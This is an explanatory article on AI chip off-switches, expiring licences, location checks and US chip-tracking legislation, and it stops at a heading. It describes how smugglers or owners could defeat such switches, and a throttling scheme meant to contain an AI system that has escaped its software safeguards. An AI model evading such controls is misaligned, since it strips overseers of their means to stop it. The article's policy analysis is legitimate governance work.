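# Chip shutdown mechanisms and compute registries as means of seizing or denying AI capability

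## AI chips, signing keys and three kinds of power over computing

A chip shutdown mechanism is a technical way for someone other than a computer chip's owner to stop the chip from working. A compute registry is an official record of who holds large groups of such chips, and of each group's location and size. Researchers have proposed using both to govern artificial intelligence (AI), whether by enforcing export rules, checking that countries are keeping an agreement, or halting a dangerous project in an emergency. The subject here is what a person, company or government that controlled the registry or the shutdown mechanism could do to everyone else.

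Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. An AI chip is a processor built for AI work in data centres, such as an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit) or a Google TPU (tensor processing unit). A cluster is many AI chips linked by fast networks so they can work on one task.

### Why frontier AI needs large clusters

Developers train an AI model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. A single chip would take far too long to train a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability, so developers split the work across many thousands of chips. These chips have to exchange partial results constantly, and one slow link can hold them all up. They therefore mostly sit close together, in one building or on one campus.

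More compute has also reliably made AI systems more capable. As compute, data and model size grow together, a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Developers responded by spending more on compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months, growing 350 million-fold in 13 years. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, or grew roughly 37- to 90-fold over the same period. Most of the remaining growth came from increased spending on bigger clusters.

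Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measures computing clusters in "H100 equivalents", a unit named after an Nvidia chip. The largest single site had about 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 and about 760,000 in late May 2026, a doubling roughly every seven months.

Running a finished model for millions of users also takes large clusters, and Sastry and colleagues noted that most AI compute goes to running models rather than training them. A developer cut off from its clusters would therefore lose its products as well as its research. But small systems can also matter. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability. Controlling large clusters therefore gives power over frontier AI and mass use, but much less over AI in general.

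### Detectable, excludable, quantifiable

The case for governing AI through its hardware rests on compute being detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Sastry and colleagues set out these properties in 2024, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeats them.

Outsiders can detect a large cluster because it is a huge industrial plant. In 2024, a typical big cluster had 20,000 H100 chips and drew some 25 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the site at New Carlisle, Indiana, now has about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for its computing hardware. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI has no authority to inspect sites, so it works from satellite images, building permits, company statements and occasional drone or thermal images. Its power estimates fall within a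 factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

Epoch AI's tracker, described on its *AI data centers* page, covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, across 86 sites. The group concentrates on large, recent sites, so the rest is not necessarily hidden, but sites below 100 megawatts are harder for it to spot. An owner could also put a cluster underground or inside another factory, though this would cost more. Satellite pictures of a cooling plant also don't show what the chips inside are computing.

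A resource is excludable if whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Data, algorithms and trained models are hard to keep from others because anyone who gets a copy can make more. A chip, however, can perform only so many operations a second, so any capacity one user takes is unavailable to others. Sastry and colleagues point out that instructions reach a chip through cables that its possessor controls and can always unplug. Hackers may break in and run their own work for a while, but the possessor can throw them out after noticing.

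Anyone with access can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Measuring what the chips have done is harder, so a regulator may know the size of a cluster but little about its use. Ansari observes that the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none of them had set up an independent technical way to check those figures.

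### A short supply chain

Sastry and colleagues added that very few firms can make these chips, which is the property that matters most to anyone who wants to build a switch into the hardware. Nvidia designs most data-centre GPUs, with a share of over 90% according to the 2024 paper. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the paper put its share of the most advanced contract manufacturing at about 90%, using a 2020 figure. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still named the same three firms as the core of the supply chain. It also cited an estimate that high-end AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips made in 2023, so a rule about them need not cover the chips in phones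 or cars.

Chip design has since become somewhat less concentrated. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than anyone else at the end of 2025, largely in TPUs of its own design, and Amazon uses its own Trainium chips. Google designs and owns its TPUs and is their main user, so a shutdown switch controlled by the designer would add little to the power Google already has over them. Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

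China is building its own supply chain. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relays a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site using only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on. But power capacity is a poor guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee, which has the most in the world.

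A few firms, and the governments with authority over them, could build the same mechanism into most advanced chips at the factory. Ansari warns that this opportunity is narrowing, and that developing the harder mechanisms and putting them into wide use could take about as long as the opportunity lasts.

### How a maker keeps a hold on a chip it has sold

Digital signatures can let a maker keep influence over a chip after selling it. A digital signature is a number attached to a file that lets others check who approved the file and whether it has been altered since. The signer first generates two linked numbers, a signing key that stays secret and a public key that goes to everyone who needs to check signatures. A computer then reduces the file to a short numerical fingerprint and uses the signing key to calculate the signature from it. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature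 matches the file's fingerprint, but cannot use that key to produce a new signature.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, shows how anyone can check a signature that only the keyholder can make. Let the public key be the pair 3 and 55, the signing key 27, and the file's fingerprint 7. The signer raises 7 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 28, as the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 28 to the 3rd power, giving 21,952, and divide by 55. The remainder is 7, which matches the fingerprint, so the signature is valid. A forger would have to work out the 27, which is easy for someone who can split 55 into 5 × 11. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, chosen so that splitting them is impractical.

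Chip makers digitally sign firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and runs its basic functions, such as power, memory and links to other chips. At the factory, the maker writes its public key, or a fingerprint of the key, into a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite. When the chip powers on, a small permanent program checks the firmware's signature before loading it. If the signature is not valid, the chip does not start. The owner can write different firmware but cannot sign it, so the chip runs only firmware its maker has approved, unless the owner finds a flaw or physically alters the silicon.

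Makers do this mainly to keep attackers from planting hostile code beneath all the other software on the machine. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that similar on-chip features stop unauthorized apps from installing on an iPhone, and that leading chip firms already ship many of the parts a governance scheme would need. A chip with its own secret key can also sign a statement itself about its identity, software or state, a process engineers call attestation.

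An off-switch is any mechanism that lets a party other than the owner stop a chip. It is a modest addition to a chip that already checks its firmware's signature. The maker adds a second check for an operating licence, which is a signed permission with an expiry date. Without a valid licence, the chip stops or slows down, so whoever holds the licence-signing key decides whether it runs. The firmware-signing key gives its holder more power, because new firmware can change what the chip does while it is running. Both keys are numbers, so a stolen copy works as well as the original.

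### Seeing, denying and seizing

Discussions of "control over compute" tend to run together three powers that need different tools and have different effects.

Seeing compute means knowing who has it, where it is and how much there is. Registries, satellite images, attestation and location verification all give this power. Location verification checks roughly where a chip is, usually from signal travel times. Denial means stopping someone else from using their compute. Seizure means taking control of someone else's compute to use it or decide how it is used.

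According to Epoch AI's records, Amazon owns the New Carlisle site and Anthropic, the AI developer, uses it. Because Amazon has possession of the chips, it is physically able to cut Anthropic off and run its own jobs on them, whether or not contracts and courts would allow it. A distant official with an off-switch for those chips could cut Anthropic off but couldn't use the chips.

Suppose an official in one country holds the key that signs licences for 100,000 AI chips in another. If the official stops signing, the chips stop when their current licences expire, and their owner loses a half-finished training run and every service that depended on the site. The official gains no computing power, however. To use the chips, the official would have to find out which building they are in and take control of it by court order, emergency law or military force. Running the site would then require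 the passwords and people who understand its power, cooling, networks and the software that spreads one job over thousands of machines. If the regular staff walk out, the new occupants may be unable to use the chips.

The holder of the signing key can disable AI chips even after someone else has seized them, by letting the chips' licences lapse. An off-switch can therefore protect against seizure as well as assist it, but it offers no protection if whoever seized the chips also has the key.

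Two methods partly avoid the need for force. A key holder can threaten to stop a cluster unless its owner runs certain work or hands over capacity. This turns the power to deny computing into some power to use it, but only while the owner would rather comply than have the cluster shut down. An intruder can also take over machines through the network, perhaps with a stolen firmware key, but the owner's staff still control the cables and electricity and can end the intrusion once they find it.

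### Where the proposals came from

Much of this vocabulary goes back to three reports from 2024, written against the background of American export policy. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but smugglers soon found ways around them.

In *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed moving part of the enforcement into the chip, so that the US government could target particular users and uses instead of whole countries (CNAS 2024). They outlined a hardened security module that would block a chip lacking up-to-date firmware or, where the rules required one, a valid licence. They estimated that leading firms could close the remaining technical gaps in 18 months to four years.

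The paper by Sastry and colleagues followed in February, with 19 authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes. It covered more ground, including an international chip registry, remote disabling and schemes in which several parties must approve a large training run. Sastry and colleagues called the enforcement ideas highly speculative, disagreed among themselves about which were desirable, and warned that the ability to disable chips remotely could itself invite abuse of power. In a RAND report the same year, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues examined what existing hardware could do. According to Ansari, they noted that Nvidia's H100 already had built-in counters for the operations it performs, which designers could adapt so that a licence caps the number of operations.

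Two years later, the three powers were at very different stages. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that monitoring through the billing and usage records of cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, could be deployed immediately. Ansari rated enforcement built into the chip itself as still among the least mature.

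## How a remote shutdown mechanism works

Most detailed designs for remotely stopping an AI chip rely on an operating licence that expires. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the whole exchange between a chip and the party that signs its licences.

### The licence cycle

The chip stores a number called its usage allowance, which works like the credit on a prepaid phone. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, and the chip does no useful computing until the allowance rises.

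A small circuit on the chip first generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce because the chip uses it only once. The chip passes the nonce to its owner's computers, which forward it to the authorizer, the party that holds the licence-signing key. If the authorizer approves, it signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.

The chip then checks that the signature is valid under a public key fixed in its circuits and that the licence matches the nonce it has just produced. If both checks succeed, it adds a set amount to its allowance. Each computing operation reduces the allowance by one. The owner normally repeats the exchange before the allowance runs out. If no new licence arrives, the allowance reaches zero and the chip stops.

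The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. A digital signature stays valid indefinitely, so without the nonce an owner could keep a chip running forever with a single licence. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new nonce matching an earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

The authorizer does not need to know what the chip is computing and never gains access to the machine. The chip holds only the public key, so someone who took it apart would not find the private key needed to sign a licence.

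### Silence as the signal to stop

Alternatively, a chip could run until it receives a signed "off" command from the authority, but the owner controls the cables and can keep the command from reaching the chip. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that an expiring licence is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. If the chip has been smuggled, the authority also may not know where to send the command. With an expiring licence, the owner gains nothing by blocking messages, because the chip stops unless a message gets through.

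Commands can still work if the authority can punish whoever ignores them. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports on a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down an AI model. It covers models that cost at least $100 million to train, and fines could reach $20 million a day. The bill concerns models rather than chips, and it relies on fines for enforcement where a licensing scheme relies on hardware. Fines may be enough to make a company with offices and bank accounts in the United States comply, but they are much less of a threat to a smuggler. A cloud company can cut off a customer without fines or licences because it already holds the chips.

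If a command system breaks down, chips that should stop keep running, whereas a breakdown in a licensing system, such as a cut cable or the closure of the authorizer's office, stops chips that should run. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. Losing the signing key would make the chips permanently useless, because the matching public key is part of the circuit and nobody could issue another valid licence. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted copies of the key in several places, though each extra copy also gives a thief another target.

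An official who shuts down chips by remote command has to issue an order, which the owner can challenge in court. If the chips instead need a licence that expires, the official can stop them by leaving the owner's renewal request unanswered, and might blame a technical fault. To help the owner, a judge would have to make the official sign the renewal, which is harder than forbidding an order. The owner also has to seek approval again every few days for as long as it owns the chips.

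### A fleet after the last signature

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips on seven-day licences, all running at full speed. It renews a seventh of the licences each day, so when the authorizer stops signing new ones, some chips have almost a full week left and others only hours. About 14,286 chips then stop each day, and the last ones stop after a week.

The company could protect itself against network failures by renewing licences earlier. If each chip requests a new licence when it has three days left, and receives four more days, its allowance always lies between three and seven days. An outage of up to three days then stops no chips, but a deliberate shutdown also has no effect for three days. After that, a quarter of the fleet stops each day.

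| Days since signing ended | Chips running, renewed at expiry | Chips running, renewed three days early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 85,714 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 57,143 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 28,571 | 50,000 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

The authorizer can speed up a shutdown by issuing shorter licences, but then a shorter outage will also stop legitimate work. Such a system is therefore poorly suited to an emergency that requires a response within the hour, unless the owner cooperates.

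The damage to the company would depend both on these numbers and on what the chips were being used for. A chatbot service could keep running as chips dropped out, though it would serve fewer customers. A training run that spans the whole fleet would halt when the first chips stopped, and the developer would have to restart it from a saved copy on fewer machines.

Power failures matter more, because the allowance resets to zero at power-on and any chip that loses electricity after signing has ended stays off. Ordinary restarts for repairs would therefore reduce the number of working chips somewhat faster than the table shows. Someone who could cut the site's electricity, even briefly, could make a week-long shutdown immediate.

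### A version for chips already in use

The quickest design to deploy needs no new hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed adding the licence check to a chip's firmware, which would let the manufacturer send it as an update to chips it had already sold. Petrie estimated that a first working version would take about three months to develop and a sturdier one six months, and that the check could be deployed within a year. Nvidia's public documents suggested that its H100 chip already had the necessary security features.

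In this version, each licence names one chip and carries a serial number. The chip accepts the licence only if that number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the number in memory that is hard to alter and adds the licence's allowance to its meter. Chips that lack suitable memory fall back on a nonce.

The 2024 design counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are the closest measure of how long the chip has been in use. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little over eight days on a chip that runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes a quota of arithmetic operations, set by a national regulator or a treaty body, so that a large training run would use up its allowance and need new approval.

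Serial numbers let an owner store several licences in advance. This helps sites without an internet connection, but it also weakens the off-switch, because an owner who expected to be refused new licences could build up a reserve. A chip that loses power forfeits the rest of its current licence, but it can start again if another is stored. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

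Because each licence names a specific chip, the authorizer also builds up a list of the chips in use, which gives it some ability to monitor compute as well as deny it.

The firmware design lets the manufacturer override the regulator. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer could sign an update that replaced the key or removed the licence check. A government that wanted sole control of the shutdown mechanism would also need control of the manufacturer's signing key.

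### Thousands of switches on one chip

If a chip has only one licence check, defeating that check defeats the whole mechanism. Petrie's 2025 design instead puts thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block generates its own nonce, needs its own licence and controls a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing data from one area to another. If a block's allowance runs out, that part stops working and the chip's results become useless. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

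The blocks take up little of the chip. Each consists mostly of a circuit for checking signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers added the protections usual in smartcards and payment terminals. But the idea could still work if the estimate were much too low, since blocks five times the size would take up only 2.5% of the chip.

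The difficulties Petrie lists are mostly about engineering and trust. Thousands of extra blocks would complicate the chip's layout, and a faulty one could stop legitimate work. Each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which might worry operators who deliberately keep their data centres off the internet. Outsiders would also need to inspect the design, the factory and the handling of the keys before they could trust the result.

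Unlike in the firmware version, the licence key is part of the silicon, so the manufacturer cannot easily change it after the sale. That protects the authorizer from the manufacturer. It also means owners could not move to a new authorizer if the first began to abuse its position, unless the original authorizer handed over the key.

### A separate processor that enforces rules

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a more ambitious plan called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. They would seal the AI chip in an enclosure with a much smaller "guarantee processor", whose design anyone could inspect. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour placing the guarantee processor on the only route for data and instructions in or out. It could then observe the AI chip's work and block it, even if nobody trusted the AI chip.

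A simple off-switch only counts usage, whereas the guarantee processor could apply rules. For example, it could require a licence only for training runs above a certain size. If it required a licence for everything, it would be an off-switch like the others. To soften that, Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline ruleset that would still allow a minimum amount of computing after the chip's licence expired.

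The rules can also expire. In one example, the guarantee processor must install an update every three months or it blocks the chip. Whoever approves updates could therefore stop chips by withholding updates, even if the chips needed no licence. An update could also change who approves later updates, so a group that gained control of the process once might shut everyone else out. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne would let designers require several parties to approve each update.

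Petrie suggests that future licences might allow a chip to run only certain AI models or approved tasks. This would bring the mechanism closer to seizure, because the holder of the signing key could refuse every task except the ones it favoured. As with a threat to stop a cluster, this would work only if the owner would rather comply than leave the chips idle.

If someone breaks into the enclosure, the system erases its secret keys and may also permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which means a remote authority could suspend a chip but not permanently disable it.

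Manufacturers could build the guarantee processor into new chips, which gives the best security but takes years. A third party might fit it to existing machines, for example by replacing the network card that connects a chip to the rest of its cluster. Software alone could produce evidence of what a chip had run, but it could not stop the owner from running something else. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that monitors a chip's work by measuring its power use but does not control that work. They set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment.

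### Slowing a chip down

A chip that has lost its licence can keep running at a reduced speed. Ansari describes a scheme from the 2024 RAND report that cuts such a chip to 1% of its normal performance. The owner of 100,000 of these chips would be left with the computing power of 1,000, too little for frontier training but perhaps enough to save files and look for faults. Intel already uses a similar method to sell processor features that customers unlock by paying.

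*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes controls that slow an AI chip to varying degrees by restricting its access to its own memory. Ma and Forzani designed them mainly for an AI system that has escaped its software safeguards, and they object to complete shutdown because it also halts harmless work on the same chip. AI chips need a constant supply of data, much of it from a shared on-chip store called the L2 cache. Three of the controls shrink this cache, delay its replies or limit how much it sends at once. A fourth restricts the smaller memory inside each processing core.

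The team tested the idea in a simulation of Nvidia's A100 chip and found that the effect depended heavily on what the chip was doing. Making the L2 cache eight times slower cut performance by 80% when the chip was writing an answer, but by only 3% when it was reading a user's prompt. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size cut performance by 80% in reading and 3% in writing. An authority that wanted to slow a whole chatbot service would therefore have to combine controls. The tests covered running AI models, not training them.

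Each control needs at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits and takes full effect within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. Ma and Forzani put the longer time at about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's speed of 1.41 billion cycles a second, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. Either delay is practically instant for the people involved.

Something still has to set the level. Ma and Forzani suggest a detector on the chip or a signed trigger from a trusted authority, and they accept that people may try to block the trigger. Like any command, an outside trigger doesn't work if it is blocked. A designer could avoid this weakness by making full speed depend on a current licence, as in the RAND scheme.

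Graded control also makes quiet interference easier. A dead cluster is obvious, but engineers might spend weeks looking for a software fault behind a 10% slowdown. Ma and Forzani hide their controls from all software on the machine to keep them out of an AI system's reach. The chip's owner could not see the setting either, unless the chip reported it some other way.

### How much tampering a switch must withstand

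All of these mechanisms sit inside hardware that the authorizer does not possess. If the owner can easily disable the switch, the authorizer can deny computing only with the owner's cooperation.

The protection does not have to be perfect. Frontier AI needs thousands of chips, so a way around it that takes skilled work on each chip may not be worth the trouble. Petrie's stated aim is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. Ansari argues that bypassing the switch should cost companies and criminal groups more than obeying the rules. Governments have better laboratories, so for them Ansari would settle for ensuring that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find.

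Today's AI chips fall short of the stronger standard. According to Ansari, the H100's security features are meant to protect cloud customers from one another, not to withstand an owner with physical access. Sealed enclosures for other security hardware are much tougher, but Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat even the best of them, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. An AI chip is also harder to seal because it can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat.

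The switch would therefore restrain a law-abiding company much more reliably than a hostile government with time and good laboratories. Similarly, letting licences lapse might stop a gang or a rebel army from using captured chips, but a major power might eventually get some of them working again.

### How close the designs are to use

Ansari rates mechanisms on a four-point scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism has a working prototype or product, and a "near-term" one needs only ordinary engineering to finish. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is technically plausible but has no working prototype. A "speculative" one is an idea without a clear route to completion.

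| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud company closing a customer's account | Currently deployable |
| Licensing built on the security features of commercial chips | Near-term |
| Licensing that can resist a government with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into hardware, including Petrie's security blocks | Requires R&D |
| flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement or slowing of chips | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
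| Several parties signing to approve a training run | Speculative |

Petrie's one-year estimate for firmware fits the second row. Petrie assumed basic security and the manufacturer's full cooperation. Where published sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The split rating for remote disablement reflects doubt that countries which import chips would accept a switch under foreign control.

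The manufacturer's cooperation may be the harder condition to meet. Only Nvidia can sign firmware for its chips, and it opposes the idea. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, the company declared that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." A government that wanted the quick version would have to persuade the company or compel it by law.

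## How chips are located after they are sold

Nvidia opposes off-switches, but it is starting to require some foreign customers to show where their chips are. The company and Congress both present such checks as a way to stop smuggling. The Center for AI Safety's briefing *The Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. Location verification only shows where chips are, but it could also be used to deny compute if chips had to pass the check to run.

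### Timing a reply

The usual proposal relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, often called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends the signature back, and the server records how long the exchange took. As in the licence cycle, the random number keeps the owner from reusing an old reply.

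Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives 1 millisecond after the server sent the challenge, the signal travelled at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is within 100 km of the server. More generally, the greatest possible distance is the signal's speed multiplied by the delay, divided by two. One server can only place the chip inside a circle, but with servers in several cities, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

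Suppose an exporter sells chips to a data centre in Singapore and wants to know whether any have gone to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A reply from Shenzhen to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre. If the server accepts only replies that arrive within 5 milliseconds, chips in Singapore will pass, even over a roundabout cable route, and chips in Shenzhen will fail. The same limit would work badly in Hanoi, because chips up to 500 km away could pass and the Chinese city of Nanning is only a little over 300 km away.

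The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for tracking, says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). A signal takes 0.8 milliseconds to travel that distance and back with no other delay, so the servers would have to be near the data centres and have very direct connections to them. The group also says that working prototypes exist on H100 chips and that a software update would be enough to install the check.

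### Errors, cheating and blind spots

Most ordinary errors make a chip look farther away than it is. Cables seldom run straight, and network equipment holds messages in queues. The chip also needs time to sign, and a delay of 5 milliseconds could make a chip in the next room appear to be up to 500 km away. A short delay is therefore good evidence that a chip is near, but a long one may only mean that the network is busy. The server can reduce the error by repeating the test and keeping the shortest time.

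A chip can appear closer to the server than it is. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a chip on a microwave link could answer within 1 millisecond from almost 150 km away. A cautious server would assume this higher speed. If the server also subtracts the usual signing time, an owner who gets the chip to sign faster could keep it somewhat farther away than the server calculates.

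The more serious trick is for a smuggler to copy the chip's secret key into another device and leave that device near the server while the chip is used abroad. The server could not distinguish the device from the chip. Copying a key takes skilled physical work on each chip, though the H100 was not built to resist it. Forwarding the server's messages to the distant chip would not help the smuggler, because the detour adds to the delay.

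Even a genuine reply doesn't show what the chip is computing or who is using it. A company in China can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the check will correctly place the chip in Malaysia. An area 80 km in radius may also contain many data centres, so an official who wanted to seize the chip would still need an address. If a smuggler unplugs a chip and never reconnects it, the replies stop, but officials can't tell from this whether the chip is in Shenzhen or in storage awaiting repair.

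### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's tracking tool began as an aid to running data centres, and the company called it "opt-in" when announcing it in December 2025. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that the tool tracked chips' locations and that Nvidia denied it contained a kill switch. Nvidia later offered it for free under the name Fleet Intelligence. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), it shows customers their GPUs around the world, monitors the machines' health and uses cryptography to check their integrity. The tool is open source.

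On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" companies outside the United States, which mostly rent out GPUs to AI developers, to use the tool. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person. The announcement came three days before senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling.

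The customer is the main user of the data, and BIS receives evidence from it in an audit. Nvidia presumably holds the data too, because it offers the tool as a managed service, which the supplier normally runs. This gives the US government much less than a live map of the world's chips, though an agency could assemble something close to one by auditing every customer often enough.

Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time of the announcement, fewer than smugglers reportedly took to China in 2024. It also works only if the customer runs its software, which a smuggler has good reason not to do. Nvidia could notice that chips it had sold were missing from the system, but it would then have to find out why.

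Nvidia can impose the tool without a new law because its customers need its chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped customers get approval for GPUs. New US export rules make approval more important. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies barred from buying such chips. The rules cover remote rental, which a location check cannot detect.

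### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Bill Huizenga, a Republican representative from Michigan, introduced a bill in Congress that would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Under the text his office published, *Chip Security Act* (2025), a company would have to tell the Commerce Department if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

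The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. Huizenga's office gave the vote as 42–0 in *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, but Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

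In June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a version to the House defence bill. Within a year of the law taking effect, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips exported to, or transferred within, a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern.

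Despite its name, the mechanism need not be part of the chip. Commerce could accept regular inspections, a statement from a reliable company that all the chips under its control are accounted for, or a timed check through a landmark server. The first two would suit sites that keep their machines off the internet. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could watch some owners more closely than others.

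The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, or to chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. Commerce could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

The bill has become less strict as it has moved through Congress. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), drafted in August 2025, would have imposed firmer duties than the version the committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

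| | August 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must check | Location | Illegal diversion, as far as practicable | Illegal diversion, in line with Commerce's own recommendations |
| Reports to Commerce | Exporters must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The final rule must include a duty to report failed checks | The final rule may include such a duty |
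| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it identifies | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Rehman also notes that the main deadline was 180 days in the May 2025 version, and that stronger mechanisms might now arrive as late as four years after the law takes effect.

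All three versions allow, but do not require, Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The Center for AI Safety assures critics that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. Commerce may choose to run the system that way, but the June text would let it demand the information for its record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chips.

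The limits on disabling chips are also looser than the bill's supporters suggest. In the June text, Huizenga included a clause under which the law may not be read as directing Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing restricts a device to a particular area). This does not forbid Commerce from requiring kill switches, although the Center for AI Safety describes the clause as explicitly forbidding them. The clause also leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged, so it would probably not stop the department from demanding an off-switch if another law allowed it.

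Commerce would also have to study improvements within two years. The study would cover any method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. A lock would fit that description, and Commerce could then cite the study to support one, though opponents would surely point to the clause on kill switches.

The bill's most likely route into law is the defence authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reports that by July 2026 senior senators planned to include the bill in their package of changes to the Senate version. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed on 3 December. House and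 Senate leaders had already agreed to include it with two other bills on chip exports. As of 4 December the bill was not yet law, and Congress was expected to release the defence package within days. The final wording on kill switches could still differ from the June text.

### What Nvidia told Foster

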